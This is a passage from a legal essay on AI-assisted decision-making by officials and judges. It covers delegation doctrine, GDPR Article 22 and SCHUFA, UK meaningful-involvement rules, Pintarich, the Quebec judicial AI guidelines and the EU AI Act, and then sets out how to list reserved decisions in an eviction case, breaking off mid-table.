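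Whether *Carltona* covers software is unsettled. UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) warned in his lecture *AI and Public Law* against assuming that it does, since legislators have seldom had automation in mind. The practical reason for *Carltona*, that ministers have too much to do, applies equally to software. But a minister can't hold a program to account as they can an official.

Sales sees less difficulty where AI merely assists an active human decision-maker, which is how most agencies would describe their systems. Anyone challenging a decision then has to show that the official wasn't active. English courts allow decision-makers to take advice but not to let someone else dictate the result. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland. His letter said his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture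 minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister.

The company in *Lavender* won because the letter revealed the policy. If the minister had followed the same policy without saying so, his refusal would have looked like any other planning judgment. An official who always follows a tool is unlikely to put that in writing.

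The rule against delegation also binds judges, and *Carltona* doesn't apply to them because they aren't a minister's officials. Any exception has to come from legislation. In England and Wales, for example, a 2018 Act lets court rules give some judicial functions to authorised staff.

### *Morgan* and the bar on questioning the decision-maker

American courts addressed the problem through the right to a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936) arose from fifty lawsuits against an order of the Secretary of Agriculture setting the maximum rates agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. The trial court struck out that allegation, but the Supreme Court restored it because the statute required a full hearing and "the one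 who decides must hear". The Court added that the Secretary's own description of his procedure didn't settle the matter.

The Court used "hear" loosely. It accepted that an examiner could take the evidence and that competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary himself considered and appraised the evidence that justified his order. Sifting and analysis are most of what AI tools now do for officials, so *Morgan* is compatible with much of their use. The Supreme Court gave judges similar latitude in *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), when it let a federal judge accept a magistrate's recommendation on disputed testimony without hearing the witnesses again.

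The case went back for trial, where the Secretary answered written questions, and he and several of his assistants testified. He had read parts of the bulky record, the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and had discussed draft findings with his staff. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court held the order void for lack of a full hearing, mainly because the agents had never had a fair chance to see and answer the government's proposed findings, not because the Secretary had read too little.

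The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, after the Secretary had set the rates again. The trial court had let the agents' lawyers question him at length about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court ruled that the trial court should not have allowed this. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that nobody may question a judge about how he reached a judgment, and that officials who decide in a similar way deserve the same respect. Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), when a decision comes with formal findings, a court may allow such questions only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

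This is why hidden reliance is so hard to prove. The decision-maker must weigh the evidence personally, but whether she did depends largely on what went on in her mind, and the challenger usually can't question her about that without signs of misconduct. Trusting a summary too much isn't normally misconduct, and if the summary contains nothing false, the order won't show that she relied on it. The homeowner in the builder's case could point out that the judgment never mentions the email about the price, but judges leave evidence out of judgments for many reasons.

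Software creates one new kind of proof, a log of which documents the official opened and for how long. The log provides some evidence about her reading without anyone asking about her thoughts. An agency might well argue that its logs are part of the deliberations that the 1941 ruling protects.

English law has no identical bar, but its procedure often has the same effect. Sales explains that when a court reviews an official's decision, it ordinarily hears no oral evidence and orders no disclosure of documents. The court relies on the public body's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly, and generally won't question that explanation without material suggesting it may be inaccurate. He expects that challenges to automated systems will force courts to admit more expert evidence and perhaps allow cross-examination.

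Litigants who suspect that a judge did not personally make a decision are even worse off, because the American bar on questioning decision-makers about how they decided began as a protection for judges. Appeal courts have ruled on judges who copied a party's text, but in those cases the judgment itself is proof of the copying.

### GDPR Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* score

Data protection law lets people challenge the software's role directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Court of Justice (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads Article 22 as applying only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

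The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, makes it harder for an organisation to fall outside the word "solely" just by putting a person at the end of the process. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

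The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned that if only the lender made a decision, the loan applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Article 22 prohibits automated decisions within its scope, whether or not the person objects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

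The ruling's weak point is that the court set no threshold for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore fall outside Article 22 if lenders followed it less closely, even if SCHUFA changed nothing.

A long Austrian dispute shows what a finding about who made a decision can rest on. The public employment service built a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they could get. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say but objected that the guidelines weren't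 binding and that some advisers might rely on the profile alone. Two weeks after *SCHUFA*, the court overturned an earlier judgment that had favoured the service and, as Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) explains, called for a fresh review.

The service won the second round in September 2025. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the evidence that persuaded the Federal Administrative Court. Advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their chances. They had training on what the system missed, such as debt and housing problems, and they could correct its result without the software reversing the correction. Managers tracked the corrections so that they could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the system's output. The court rejected expert evidence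 that people tend to follow algorithms anyway, because it saw no sign that these advisers did.

That last step is doubtful, because most of this evidence concerns how the service designed the process, and the experts argued that people follow algorithms even in well-designed processes. The share of results that advisers changed would have been more direct evidence, though not conclusive.

Article 22 contains no general exemption for courts, so a judge who let a program set someone's damages would need one of the three exceptions. However, data protection authorities can't supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, which leaves enforcement mostly to other judges. The article also protects only individuals, so a company that lost a case decided by a program could not use it. The EU AI Act has its own rules for AI in courts.

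### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

*SCHUFA* came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts, and the UK has since rewritten its version of Article 22. The new rules, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

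The Act doesn't define "meaningful". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), offers criteria. The reviewer should have the authority and discretion to change the result, understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the decision, and review it while she can still affect the outcome. The ICO expects this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough, and it tells organisations to record how the person took part. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

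An agency also cannot make up for a missing review by offering one after the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards* distinguishes human *involvement*, which comes before the decision and determines whether it was automated, from human *intervention*, which is a remedy for someone who has already received an automated decision.

Failing the test now has milder consequences than under the old law. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Most automated decisions are lawful if the organisation informs people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. These require either explicit consent or a substantial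 public interest. If the organisation relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

A practical weakness of these tests is that organisations classify their own systems first. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment tools. Many described the tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful part in the result. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could define a two-minute review as sufficient. The Act already applies a much weaker test to the intelligence services, under which a decision isn't entirely automated if a person has an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it, even if they never use it.

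*When is a decision automated* argues more broadly that legal definitions of this kind fit poorly with systems that assist people instead of replacing them. Both the EU and the UK tests classify decisions as automated or not, but the official in the benefits agency may read one file closely and skim the next. British courts also have to follow the Act when they process personal data, but, as in the EU, the regulator can't supervise their judicial work.

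### *Pintarich* and the unread letter

All of these tests assume that somebody or something made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about whether there had been a decision.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official named Celantano spoke to both men, then entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter stated that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described that figure as including interest. Celantano didn't read it before it went out. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later maintained that it had never decided whether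 to waive the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a small part.

All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole debt, but two of them still found against him. Those two held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had never considered the waiver, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to grant it, so nobody had reached the conclusion that the letter expressed.

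Justice Kerr dissented. He would have looked at whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Otherwise, he argued, agencies could disown their letters by giving evidence about what an official had been thinking. He compared Celantano to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread. The majority thought such cases would be rare, but Kerr doubted it because agencies already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

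The majority's test makes a person's thinking essential. This protected the agency here, although it sounds like a safeguard against rubber-stamping, because the agency's own official gave the evidence proving that he hadn't thought about the waiver. The test could also mean that a fully automated refusal isn't a decision, which would leave a court with nothing to review. The majority accepted that its test might not suit every context. Some statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the agency's decision.

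Kerr's approach better protects people who rely on official letters, but it can't show that a person made the decision, because a letter that nobody read would qualify. Still, his view is probably right for court orders. He observed that an order is a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended, and that the remedy is correction or appeal. Judge Wingate didn't intend his order to take the form it did, but nobody could safely have ignored it.

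### The benefits official under each test

The official's approval rate and review time are weaker evidence than they seem. If the tool's refusals are right 98% of the time, a careful reviewer would approve about 98% of them. Two minutes may be enough to review a claim that missed a fixed deadline but far too little for one with forty pages of medical reports. Most of the tests therefore require evidence of what the files contained and what she did with them.

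| Test | Likely conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation and *Carltona* | Her decision, unless she let the tool dictate it | Instructions, targets or habits that show she approved refusals automatically |
| *Morgan* | Unlawful, if the law required a hearing and she didn't weigh the evidence | Logs or documents, since the claimant usually can't question her |
| Article 22 and *SCHUFA* | The tool probably made the decision | How often a refusal follows the tool's proposal, and what her review adds |
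| UK Act | Probably no meaningful human involvement | Records of each review, and of her training and authority |
| *Pintarich*, majority | A decision, if she meant to refuse the claim | What she had in mind when she approved it |
| *Pintarich*, dissent | A decision | The letter, her authority and the agency's normal practice |

On delegation, Sales suggests that using AI could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, the authority and competence to change the result, and consideration of all the relevant data. The 2% of refusals that the decision-maker rejects help the agency to show authority, but they are little evidence of how she handled the other 98%. In Britain the question of delegation might not arise, because section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make many of the Secretary of State's benefit decisions, provided that an officer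 is responsible for its operation.

*Morgan* would help only if the law required a hearing before the refusal. Many benefit schemes provide a hearing only on appeal, so the duty to weigh the evidence falls on the person who hears the appeal.

Under *SCHUFA*, 98% looks very much like "almost all cases". The agency could answer that *SCHUFA* involved a separate credit agency and lender, whereas here one agency runs the tool and employs the official, so the claimant knows whom to ask for an explanation. That distinction is fair but probably not enough, because in a June 2026 ruling the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) treated third-party decisions as just one example of decisions in which an automated result plays a decisive role. The official's involvement also compares badly with that of the Austrian advisers, who interviewed every jobseeker. If the tool did make the decisions, the refusals would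 be unlawful unless legislation authorised them with proper safeguards or another exception applied.

The agency would probably fail the UK test too, at least for the longer files, because the ICO expects the reviewer to take the relevant data into account every time. Her careful work on the few claims she saved from refusal wouldn't count as review of the others. But the agency could keep refusing claims this way if it provided the safeguards and, for claims involving health data, met the stricter conditions.

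Unlike Celantano, the official knew that she was refusing a claim, which may be all the mental process that the *Pintarich* majority required. If she had approved a whole batch with one click, without looking at the names, a court might find that she had reached no conclusion on any of the claims, which would then still be open. A claimant might welcome that, or might find that there was no refusal to appeal against.

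Many claimants would do better to appeal on the merits, where the law allows it, than to make these arguments. A British tribunal can decide entitlement afresh without finding out who or what originally refused the claim. The claimant may get the money this way, but the official can go on reviewing claims in two minutes each.

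## Writing the list of reserved decisions

The benefits agency asked its official to approve proposed refusals but never specified what she had to decide about each claim. An institution can avoid this by listing its reserved decisions before anyone opens a file. The main difficulty is spotting them, because some look like routine work.

### A calculation that contains a finding of fact

Suppose a law requires a court to evict any tenant who owes at least two months' rent on the day of the hearing. The judge cannot consider the tenant's circumstances, and chooses only the date by which the tenant must leave.

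One tenant's rent is £900 a month, so her threshold is £1,800. Seven months' rent, or £6,300, has fallen due, and both sides agree that she has paid £4,050. She says she also handed the letting agent £600 in cash, which the agent denies.

If she didn't pay the £600, she owes £2,250, or two and a half months' rent, and the court must evict her. If she did, she owes £1,650 and can stay. Whether she keeps her home therefore depends on whether the judge believes her or the agent.

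A court could easily classify "calculate the arrears" as a task, because anyone can check a subtraction. Software that reads the landlord's rent ledger will report arrears of £2,250, and a clerk who compares that figure with the ledger will find that they match. But the ledger doesn't include the cash, so neither the software's figure nor the clerk's check accounts for it. When the file reaches the judge, the form may already show that the tenant is over the threshold, and the judge may think only the moving date is left to decide.

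### Four ways to draw the line

A court could reserve decisions by *function*, the kind of judging involved, such as assessing credibility, weighing evidence or exercising discretion. Lawyers already describe judging in these terms, so judges will recognise the entries. The risk is that whoever writes the list will judge a step's importance by its name. A list that reserved discretion but not arithmetic would let software decide whether the tenant had to move and leave the judge to choose only the date.

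Another option is to reserve decisions by *consequence*, so that a person decides whenever someone could lose their liberty, their children or their home. The court office can apply this rule on the day a claim arrives, because the type of claim usually shows what is at stake. The rule would cover the eviction case, whatever anyone called the calculation. But it would also require a person to add up seven months' rent, and it would not cover the builder's case, where the homeowner lost £6,000 because of a missing email.

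Consequence rules also tend to become too broad. According to DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026*, India's draft regulations would bar courts from using "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can inspect, where those systems may affect personal liberty or legal rights. Nearly every court case affects someone's legal rights, so this rule hardly separates serious cases from minor ones.

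Reserving by *finality* means that a person makes the last decision a party can seek, as Vos proposes for pension disputes. An agency could then automate its earlier decisions fairly cheaply. But whether a decision is final depends on what people do as well as on what the law allows. A tenant who can't afford to appeal, or who has already moved out, gets her last decision at the first hearing. A court that reserves decisions this way needs to know how many people challenge the earlier decisions and how soon those decisions take effect.

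The remaining option is to reserve decisions by *effect*, so that a person decides anything that could change the result, whatever the step is called. This option best fits the purpose of reserving decisions, but it is the hardest to apply in advance, because nobody knows whether a missing document would have changed the result until someone finds it.

A decision's effect on the outcome is easier to judge when the law sets a number. The tenant's arrears of £2,250 are £450 over the £1,800 threshold, so a disputed payment could save her home only if it is more than £450. Software can calculate the arrears with and without the disputed payment and flag every case in which the two totals fall on different sides of the threshold. A dispute over £400 would still need a decision, since it changes how much she owes, but the court would know that the eviction didn't depend on it.

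A good list probably needs more than one of these criteria. Defining decisions by function produces entries that judges can recognise, and defining them by effect catches decisions that dull names would otherwise hide. Consequence is more useful for choosing where to look hardest for hidden decisions than for writing the entries.

### The Quebec guidelines

Quebec's courts combine function and effect. The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, dated 31 August 2026, are shared guidelines for judges of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts on using generative AI. They start from the principle that no judge may delegate to generative AI any part of the power to decide.

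Section 4.2 lists uses that the courts don't recommend. Judges should not use generative AI for substantive legal reasoning, for analysing facts or classifying them legally, for assessing evidence or credibility, or for deciding who wins. They also should not use it to write any part of the analysis, justification or orders in a judgment, or to look for outside information that could influence the decision, unless the parties have had a chance to argue about that information.

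Section 4.3 adds a test meant to draw a clear line. A judge must not use AI if its use has the *purpose or effect* of determining the legal outcome, assessing credibility, interpreting disputed facts, interpreting the relevance of the facts, or formulating the reasons. Because the test includes "effect", a use can fail even when the judge has no improper purpose, such as when she asks for a neutral summary of the tenant's file. If she relies on a summary that leaves out the cash payment, the summary has determined the outcome and the use fails the test.

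But she can't know that when she makes the request. The effect test can therefore only work alongside section 5.3, which requires the judge to check everything the tool generates against her notes, the recording, the transcript or the source document. She also has to look for omissions when she does this, because confirming that each sentence in the summary is true won't show her that it leaves out the cash.

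#### Descriptive and normative selection

Under section 5.2, judges may consider using AI to correct or translate the language of texts they have already written (but not draft judgments), do administrative work unconnected with legal reasoning, prepare chronologies of facts they have already identified, write strictly descriptive summaries, and find information in a specific document given to the tool. The guidelines then distinguish descriptive selection, which a tool may assist with, from normative selection, which only the judge may do.

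The distinction is good but hard to apply to summaries, because every summary leaves something out, and choosing what to leave out usually means judging what is relevant. The chronology rule suggests a solution, since it has the judge identify the facts and the tool only put them in order. A judge could ask a tool to list every payment the tenant mentions in her testimony, with the transcript page for each. The judge would then have chosen what matters, and anyone could check that the list is complete. If the judge asked for "the key points" instead, the tool would be choosing what matters.

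#### The eight-step self-assessment

An annex offers judges a grid for assessing a planned use before they begin. Suppose the judge in the eviction case wants that list of payments from an official transcript. She would work through these steps:

1. *Nature of the task.* Does it concern, directly or indirectly, legal reasoning, the assessment of evidence, the outcome or the analytical reasons?
2. *Role of the AI.* Is it only a secondary aid, rather than a source of authority, reasoning or decisions?
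3. *Content requested.* Is she asking only for language work, a chronology of facts already identified, a strictly descriptive summary or a search of a closed source?
4. *Absence of interpretation.* Do her instructions ask the tool to interpret facts, choose what is relevant, draw conclusions, assess credibility or consistency, or steer her reasoning?
5. *Data.* Would she be entering a draft judgment, notes on a current case or legally protected information? If the material comes from a party or someone else, has she checked its content, origin and format?
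6. *Verification.* Can she check all of the output, explain how she used it, take full responsibility for it and reject any suggestion without giving a reason?
7. *Anchoring.* Has she worked out her own analysis first, kept a record of it, and avoided using generated text as the starting point for her reasons?
8. *Public confidence.* Could she explain the use to a colleague, and would it survive institutional scrutiny and hypothetical disclosure without damaging public trust?

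At almost every step, an answer of "uncertain" means that the courts advise against the use.

The list of payments does well at most steps of the grid but arguably fails the first. Listing what the tenant says she paid helps prepare the decision on whether to believe her, so it *indirectly* concerns the assessment of evidence. But section 4.1 of the guidelines covers only activities that *directly* affect the power to decide, and section 5.2 expressly allows descriptive summaries of testimony. Taken literally, the grid rules out a use that the guidelines allow. The courts probably didn't intend this, but a cautious judge could reasonably stop at the first step.

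The fourth step has the opposite weakness because it examines only the judge's instructions, while section 4.3 also covers effects. A neutral request passes even if the answer is slanted.

The fifth step may exclude more than any other. According to a note in the grid, very little information about a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories, and judges should treat doubtful material as protected. The guidelines also advise against giving recordings to a generative tool until the courts have evaluated one for that purpose. Some of what section 5.2 permits is therefore unavailable for now, for reasons that have little to do with who decides. A better tool could resolve these confidentiality and security problems without changing which decisions belong to the judge, so a list should separate restrictions based on those problems from decisions reserved to the judge.

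#### Recommendations and software limits

The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), which announced the guidelines on 4 September, describes them as recommendations. They contain no penalties and no duty to report the use of AI. The grid has even less force, since judges may adapt it or ignore it.

The wording doesn't always match that status. Section 4.2 lists uses that are "not recommended", while section 4.3 lists things judges "must not" do. One explanation may be that chief justices are reluctant to tell independent judges how to work. The ban on delegating decisions is probably binding even without the guidelines, because a judge's power to decide is personal. But a judge who lets AI summarise testimony badly has only departed from a recommendation, and the guidelines don't provide for any consequence.

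The Superior Court of Québec had earlier tried to enforce some limits through software. Its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) describes a pilot of chatbots that help judges with language, translation, technical questions and finding references in legislation and internal documents. The court configured them to decline other requests, such as interpreting texts, summarising long ones, drafting any part of a judgment or giving a legal opinion. The configuration makes these limits harder to ignore, but only within the chatbots. The court could do no more than "strongly" discourage judges from using other tools.

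### England and Wales, and India

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), issued in England and Wales, has no effect test and lists fewer discouraged uses. It treats summarising large bodies of text as potentially useful. It advises against using AI for legal research to find new information the judge can't verify. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This reason depends on the chatbots' competence, and GPT-5's perfect score in the car accident experiment suggests that it is already weakening.

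The same guidance requires judges to always read the underlying documents, and this rule matters more than its lists. In the eviction case, a judge who followed it would come across the tenant's account of the cash, whatever the software had calculated. The rule is safe in principle, but following it takes up much of the time that a summary saves, so judges may skip the reading when they are busy.

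The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, guides the senior judges and officials who introduce AI tools. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or use of discretion. A steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, must assess the risks of new products and uses before they go ahead.

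The statement also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, as Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. A judge could do all of this for the £2,250 figure, find that it matches the ledger and that the subtraction is correct, and still get the eviction wrong. Reserving the decision about the cash would make it clear that she has to make it, which a duty to approve outputs does not do.

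India's draft regulations come closer to naming decisions. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) describes lists of permitted and forbidden uses that the Supreme Court published for comment in June. Courts could use AI to find defects in new filings, schedule hearings and prioritize cases. Regulation 20 would forbid using AI to reach judicial outcomes such as judgments, sentences and findings on whether a witness is credible.

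Another provision says that no outcome, including a finding of fact, may come from algorithmic decision-making "alone". This is poorly matched with Regulation 20, because a judge who reads a program's view of the agent's credibility and then agrees with it may have broken that regulation without relying on the program alone. The word "alone" also lets people argue, as in *SCHUFA*, that having a person at the end of the process is enough. The separate mention of findings of fact is helpful because it would apply to the £600 as well as to the eviction order.

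The draft rules would take effect in the Supreme Court and in each High Court's area only from a date set by that court's chief justice, according to *AI in the Judiciary*, an exam-preparation guide from Vajiram and Ravi. In November 2026 Jagran, a Hindi-language news outlet, still called the rules a draft.

India's Gujarat High Court has adopted stricter rules. It prohibits the use of AI for adjudication, legal reasoning, substantive orders and drafting judgments, and in bail and sentencing, according to the Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts*. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat High Court releases strict policy on use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the policy also covers court staff, legal assistants and interns. Including them is sensible because a law clerk used Perplexity on Judge Wingate's draft.

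### How the EU AI Act classifies court tools

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, mostly regulates AI tools and leaves courts to decide how to divide work between people and AI. Annex III lists the uses that make a system "high-risk", including, in point 8(a), systems intended to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to a concrete set of facts. Point 8(a) also covers similar tools for arbitration and other dispute resolution that produces legal effects for the parties.

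A court may use a high-risk system if it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and that the Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk.

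Two parts of the Act let court tools avoid the label. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes purely administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments. Article 6(3) then exempts some systems that would otherwise count. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
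- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person reviews it properly
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

These exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, and the Commission reads them narrowly. A tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" performs more than a narrow procedural task, because it makes a value judgment. A tool can count as preparatory if it supplies general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends a result in the case. The Commission's reading resembles Quebec's distinction between descriptive and normative selection. However, providers assess their own systems and have an interest in finding them exempt.

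The Commission's examples show how the line between high-risk and exempt software would work in court. Software that drafts orders for payment is high-risk even if nobody disputes the debt, because drafting the order is so close to making the decision. Software that sorts new claims by type is exempt unless it also recommends whether the court should admit a claim. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and flags factual questions the draft doesn't address is exempt, as long as it doesn't suggest answers.

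Providers can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless parts. In one example, a system extracts facts from similar claims, searches for earlier decisions and proposes text for the judgment. A separate tool that only extracted the facts might be exempt as preparation. The Commission treats the parts as one high-risk system because together they can influence the outcome. By the same reasoning, a tool that only reads the rent ledger might be exempt, but a product that also compares the arrears with the threshold and drafts the eviction order would not be.

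Different policies treat the same tool quite differently:

| Use | Quebec guidelines | England and Wales | EU AI Act, draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Not recommended until the courts have evaluated a tool | Piloted | Not high-risk |
| Building a chronology | Possible, from facts the judge has identified | Piloted | Not high-risk if the tool doesn't evaluate the evidence |
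| Summarising testimony | Possible if strictly descriptive | Potentially useful, but the judge must read the documents | May be high-risk if the tool selects key arguments |
| Finding case law | Searching a closed source is possible | Not recommended for finding law the judge can't verify | High-risk if the tool picks precedents to fit the facts |
| Proofreading a draft judgment | Excluded | Not listed in the guidance | Exempt if the content doesn't change |
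| Drafting the reasons | Not recommended | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | High-risk, so allowed with safeguards |

The chronology row shows a disagreement between the Commission and Quebec. Under the Commission's draft, a tool can reconstruct a timeline from different pieces of evidence without being high-risk, because it organises material without analysing it. Quebec's judges may use such a tool only for facts they have already picked out. Quebec's limit is better, because a tool that builds its own timeline from 300 pages has to select which events to include, and the judge may never see an event it leaves out.

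The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in Annex III. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026. Those guidelines may change some of these examples. A court buying software now would still be wise to ask the provider how it classifies the product and why.

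### How to write the list

A court has to work out its list of reserved decisions from its own procedures, one type of case at a time, because none of these policies provides a finished one. They mostly describe uses of AI, and they assign responsibility to "the judge" without identifying the questions she has to answer.

#### Make an inventory of the steps

The inventory should begin when a claim arrives and end when the order takes effect. It should record what people do, which often differs from the official procedure. For evictions, that means sitting with the clerks who open the claims and finding out where each number on the judge's form comes from. The inventory should also include steps that software already performs, such as automatically completing a box marked "arrears over two months", even if nobody in the office thinks of them as AI.

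#### Split the mixed steps

The court should then classify each step as a task or a decision, and split any step that contains both.

"Calculate the arrears" combines several tasks with a decision. Listing the months in which rent fell due is a task if both sides agree on them, and so is listing the payments that each side reports. Whether the tenant paid the disputed £600 is a decision for the judge. Once the judge has made it, subtracting the payments from the rent due and comparing the result with £1,800 are tasks.

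Other inputs can also hide decisions. If the tenant correctly argued that the seventh month's rent wasn't due until after the hearing, only £5,400 would have fallen due. She would owe £1,350 even if the cash weren't counted, and the eviction would fail. If she had instead spent the £600 on repairing the boiler and deducted it from the rent, the judge would have to interpret the tenancy agreement and the law on deductions. A court can't foresee every such dispute, but it can require that any disputed input go to the judge before software uses it.

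Splitting a decision adds work, since someone has to record and maintain each new decision point. It makes sense to stop when the only choices left to separate, such as the font, could not affect a party's legal position.

#### Name the person

Each entry should be a question that a person can answer, such as "Did the tenant pay the agent £600?" An entry like "human review of arrears" doesn't specify what the reviewer has to decide, so she can satisfy it by checking only the arithmetic.

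The list should then assign the question to a role, and the case record should name the person who fills that role that day. In the eviction case, this has to be the judge who hears the tenant and the agent, because the answer depends on which of them she believes. For smaller decisions, a court might name a legal officer, if the law lets staff make them. The court should also name a substitute for when that person is away, or whoever has the file open will tend to make the decision.

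#### Set the default for doubt

Some steps will be hard to classify. The Quebec courts advise judges to abstain from using AI when in doubt, and the steering group in England and Wales has to assess new uses before they begin. Both leave it to whoever wants to use the software to show that the use is acceptable. This is right for most courts, because losing time by reserving too many decisions is less serious than making mistakes that the court may not discover because it reserved too few.

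A court also needs a default for when a single case is unclear. Suppose a tenant without a lawyer writes on her form, "I gave Dave the rest in March." A tool might well classify this as a comment rather than a disputed payment, and send the case to the track for undisputed claims. A safer rule would treat any mention of a payment that isn't in the ledger as a dispute, however vague. Judges will spend a few minutes on each of these disputes, and some will turn out to be unfounded, but that seems worthwhile to avoid evictions that no person really decided.

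#### Fix who may change the list, and when

If nobody controls the list, it will shrink. A clerk under pressure will start to treat a reserved decision as a formality, or a software update will fill in a box that used to be blank. The Superior Court of Québec made its Chief Justice responsible for the pilot's governance framework. India's draft would create a permanent national body that includes judges, a government representative and outside experts. A single court doesn't need such a body, but it should give control of the list to someone with judicial authority, not to the software's supplier or the budget team.

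Adding a decision to the list should be easier than removing one. Any judge who notices a problem could add an entry temporarily, while removing an entry could require the chief judge's approval, a written reason and a check that the original ground for reserving the decision no longer applies. Each version of the list should carry a date, so that anyone examining an old case can find the version that applied.

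The Quebec courts promise periodic review but set no interval. A yearly review would be a reasonable start, with extra reviews when the software or the law changes or an appeal court issues a relevant ruling. Suppose the legislature raised the eviction threshold from two months' rent to three, or £2,700. The tenant would then fall below it whether she owed £2,250 or £1,650. The disputed £600 would still affect her debt, but not whether she could be evicted. Disputes in other tenants' cases would decide eviction instead, and software that still used the old £1,800 threshold would flag the wrong cases.

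### The finished list for the eviction case

The court's working document for this type of claim might look like this. It includes both the tasks and the reserved decisions so that everyone can see the boundary between them.

| Step | Status | Who does it | Default for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the months' rent due | Task | Software, with a clerk checking the tenancy agreement | If either side disputes a month, the judge decides |
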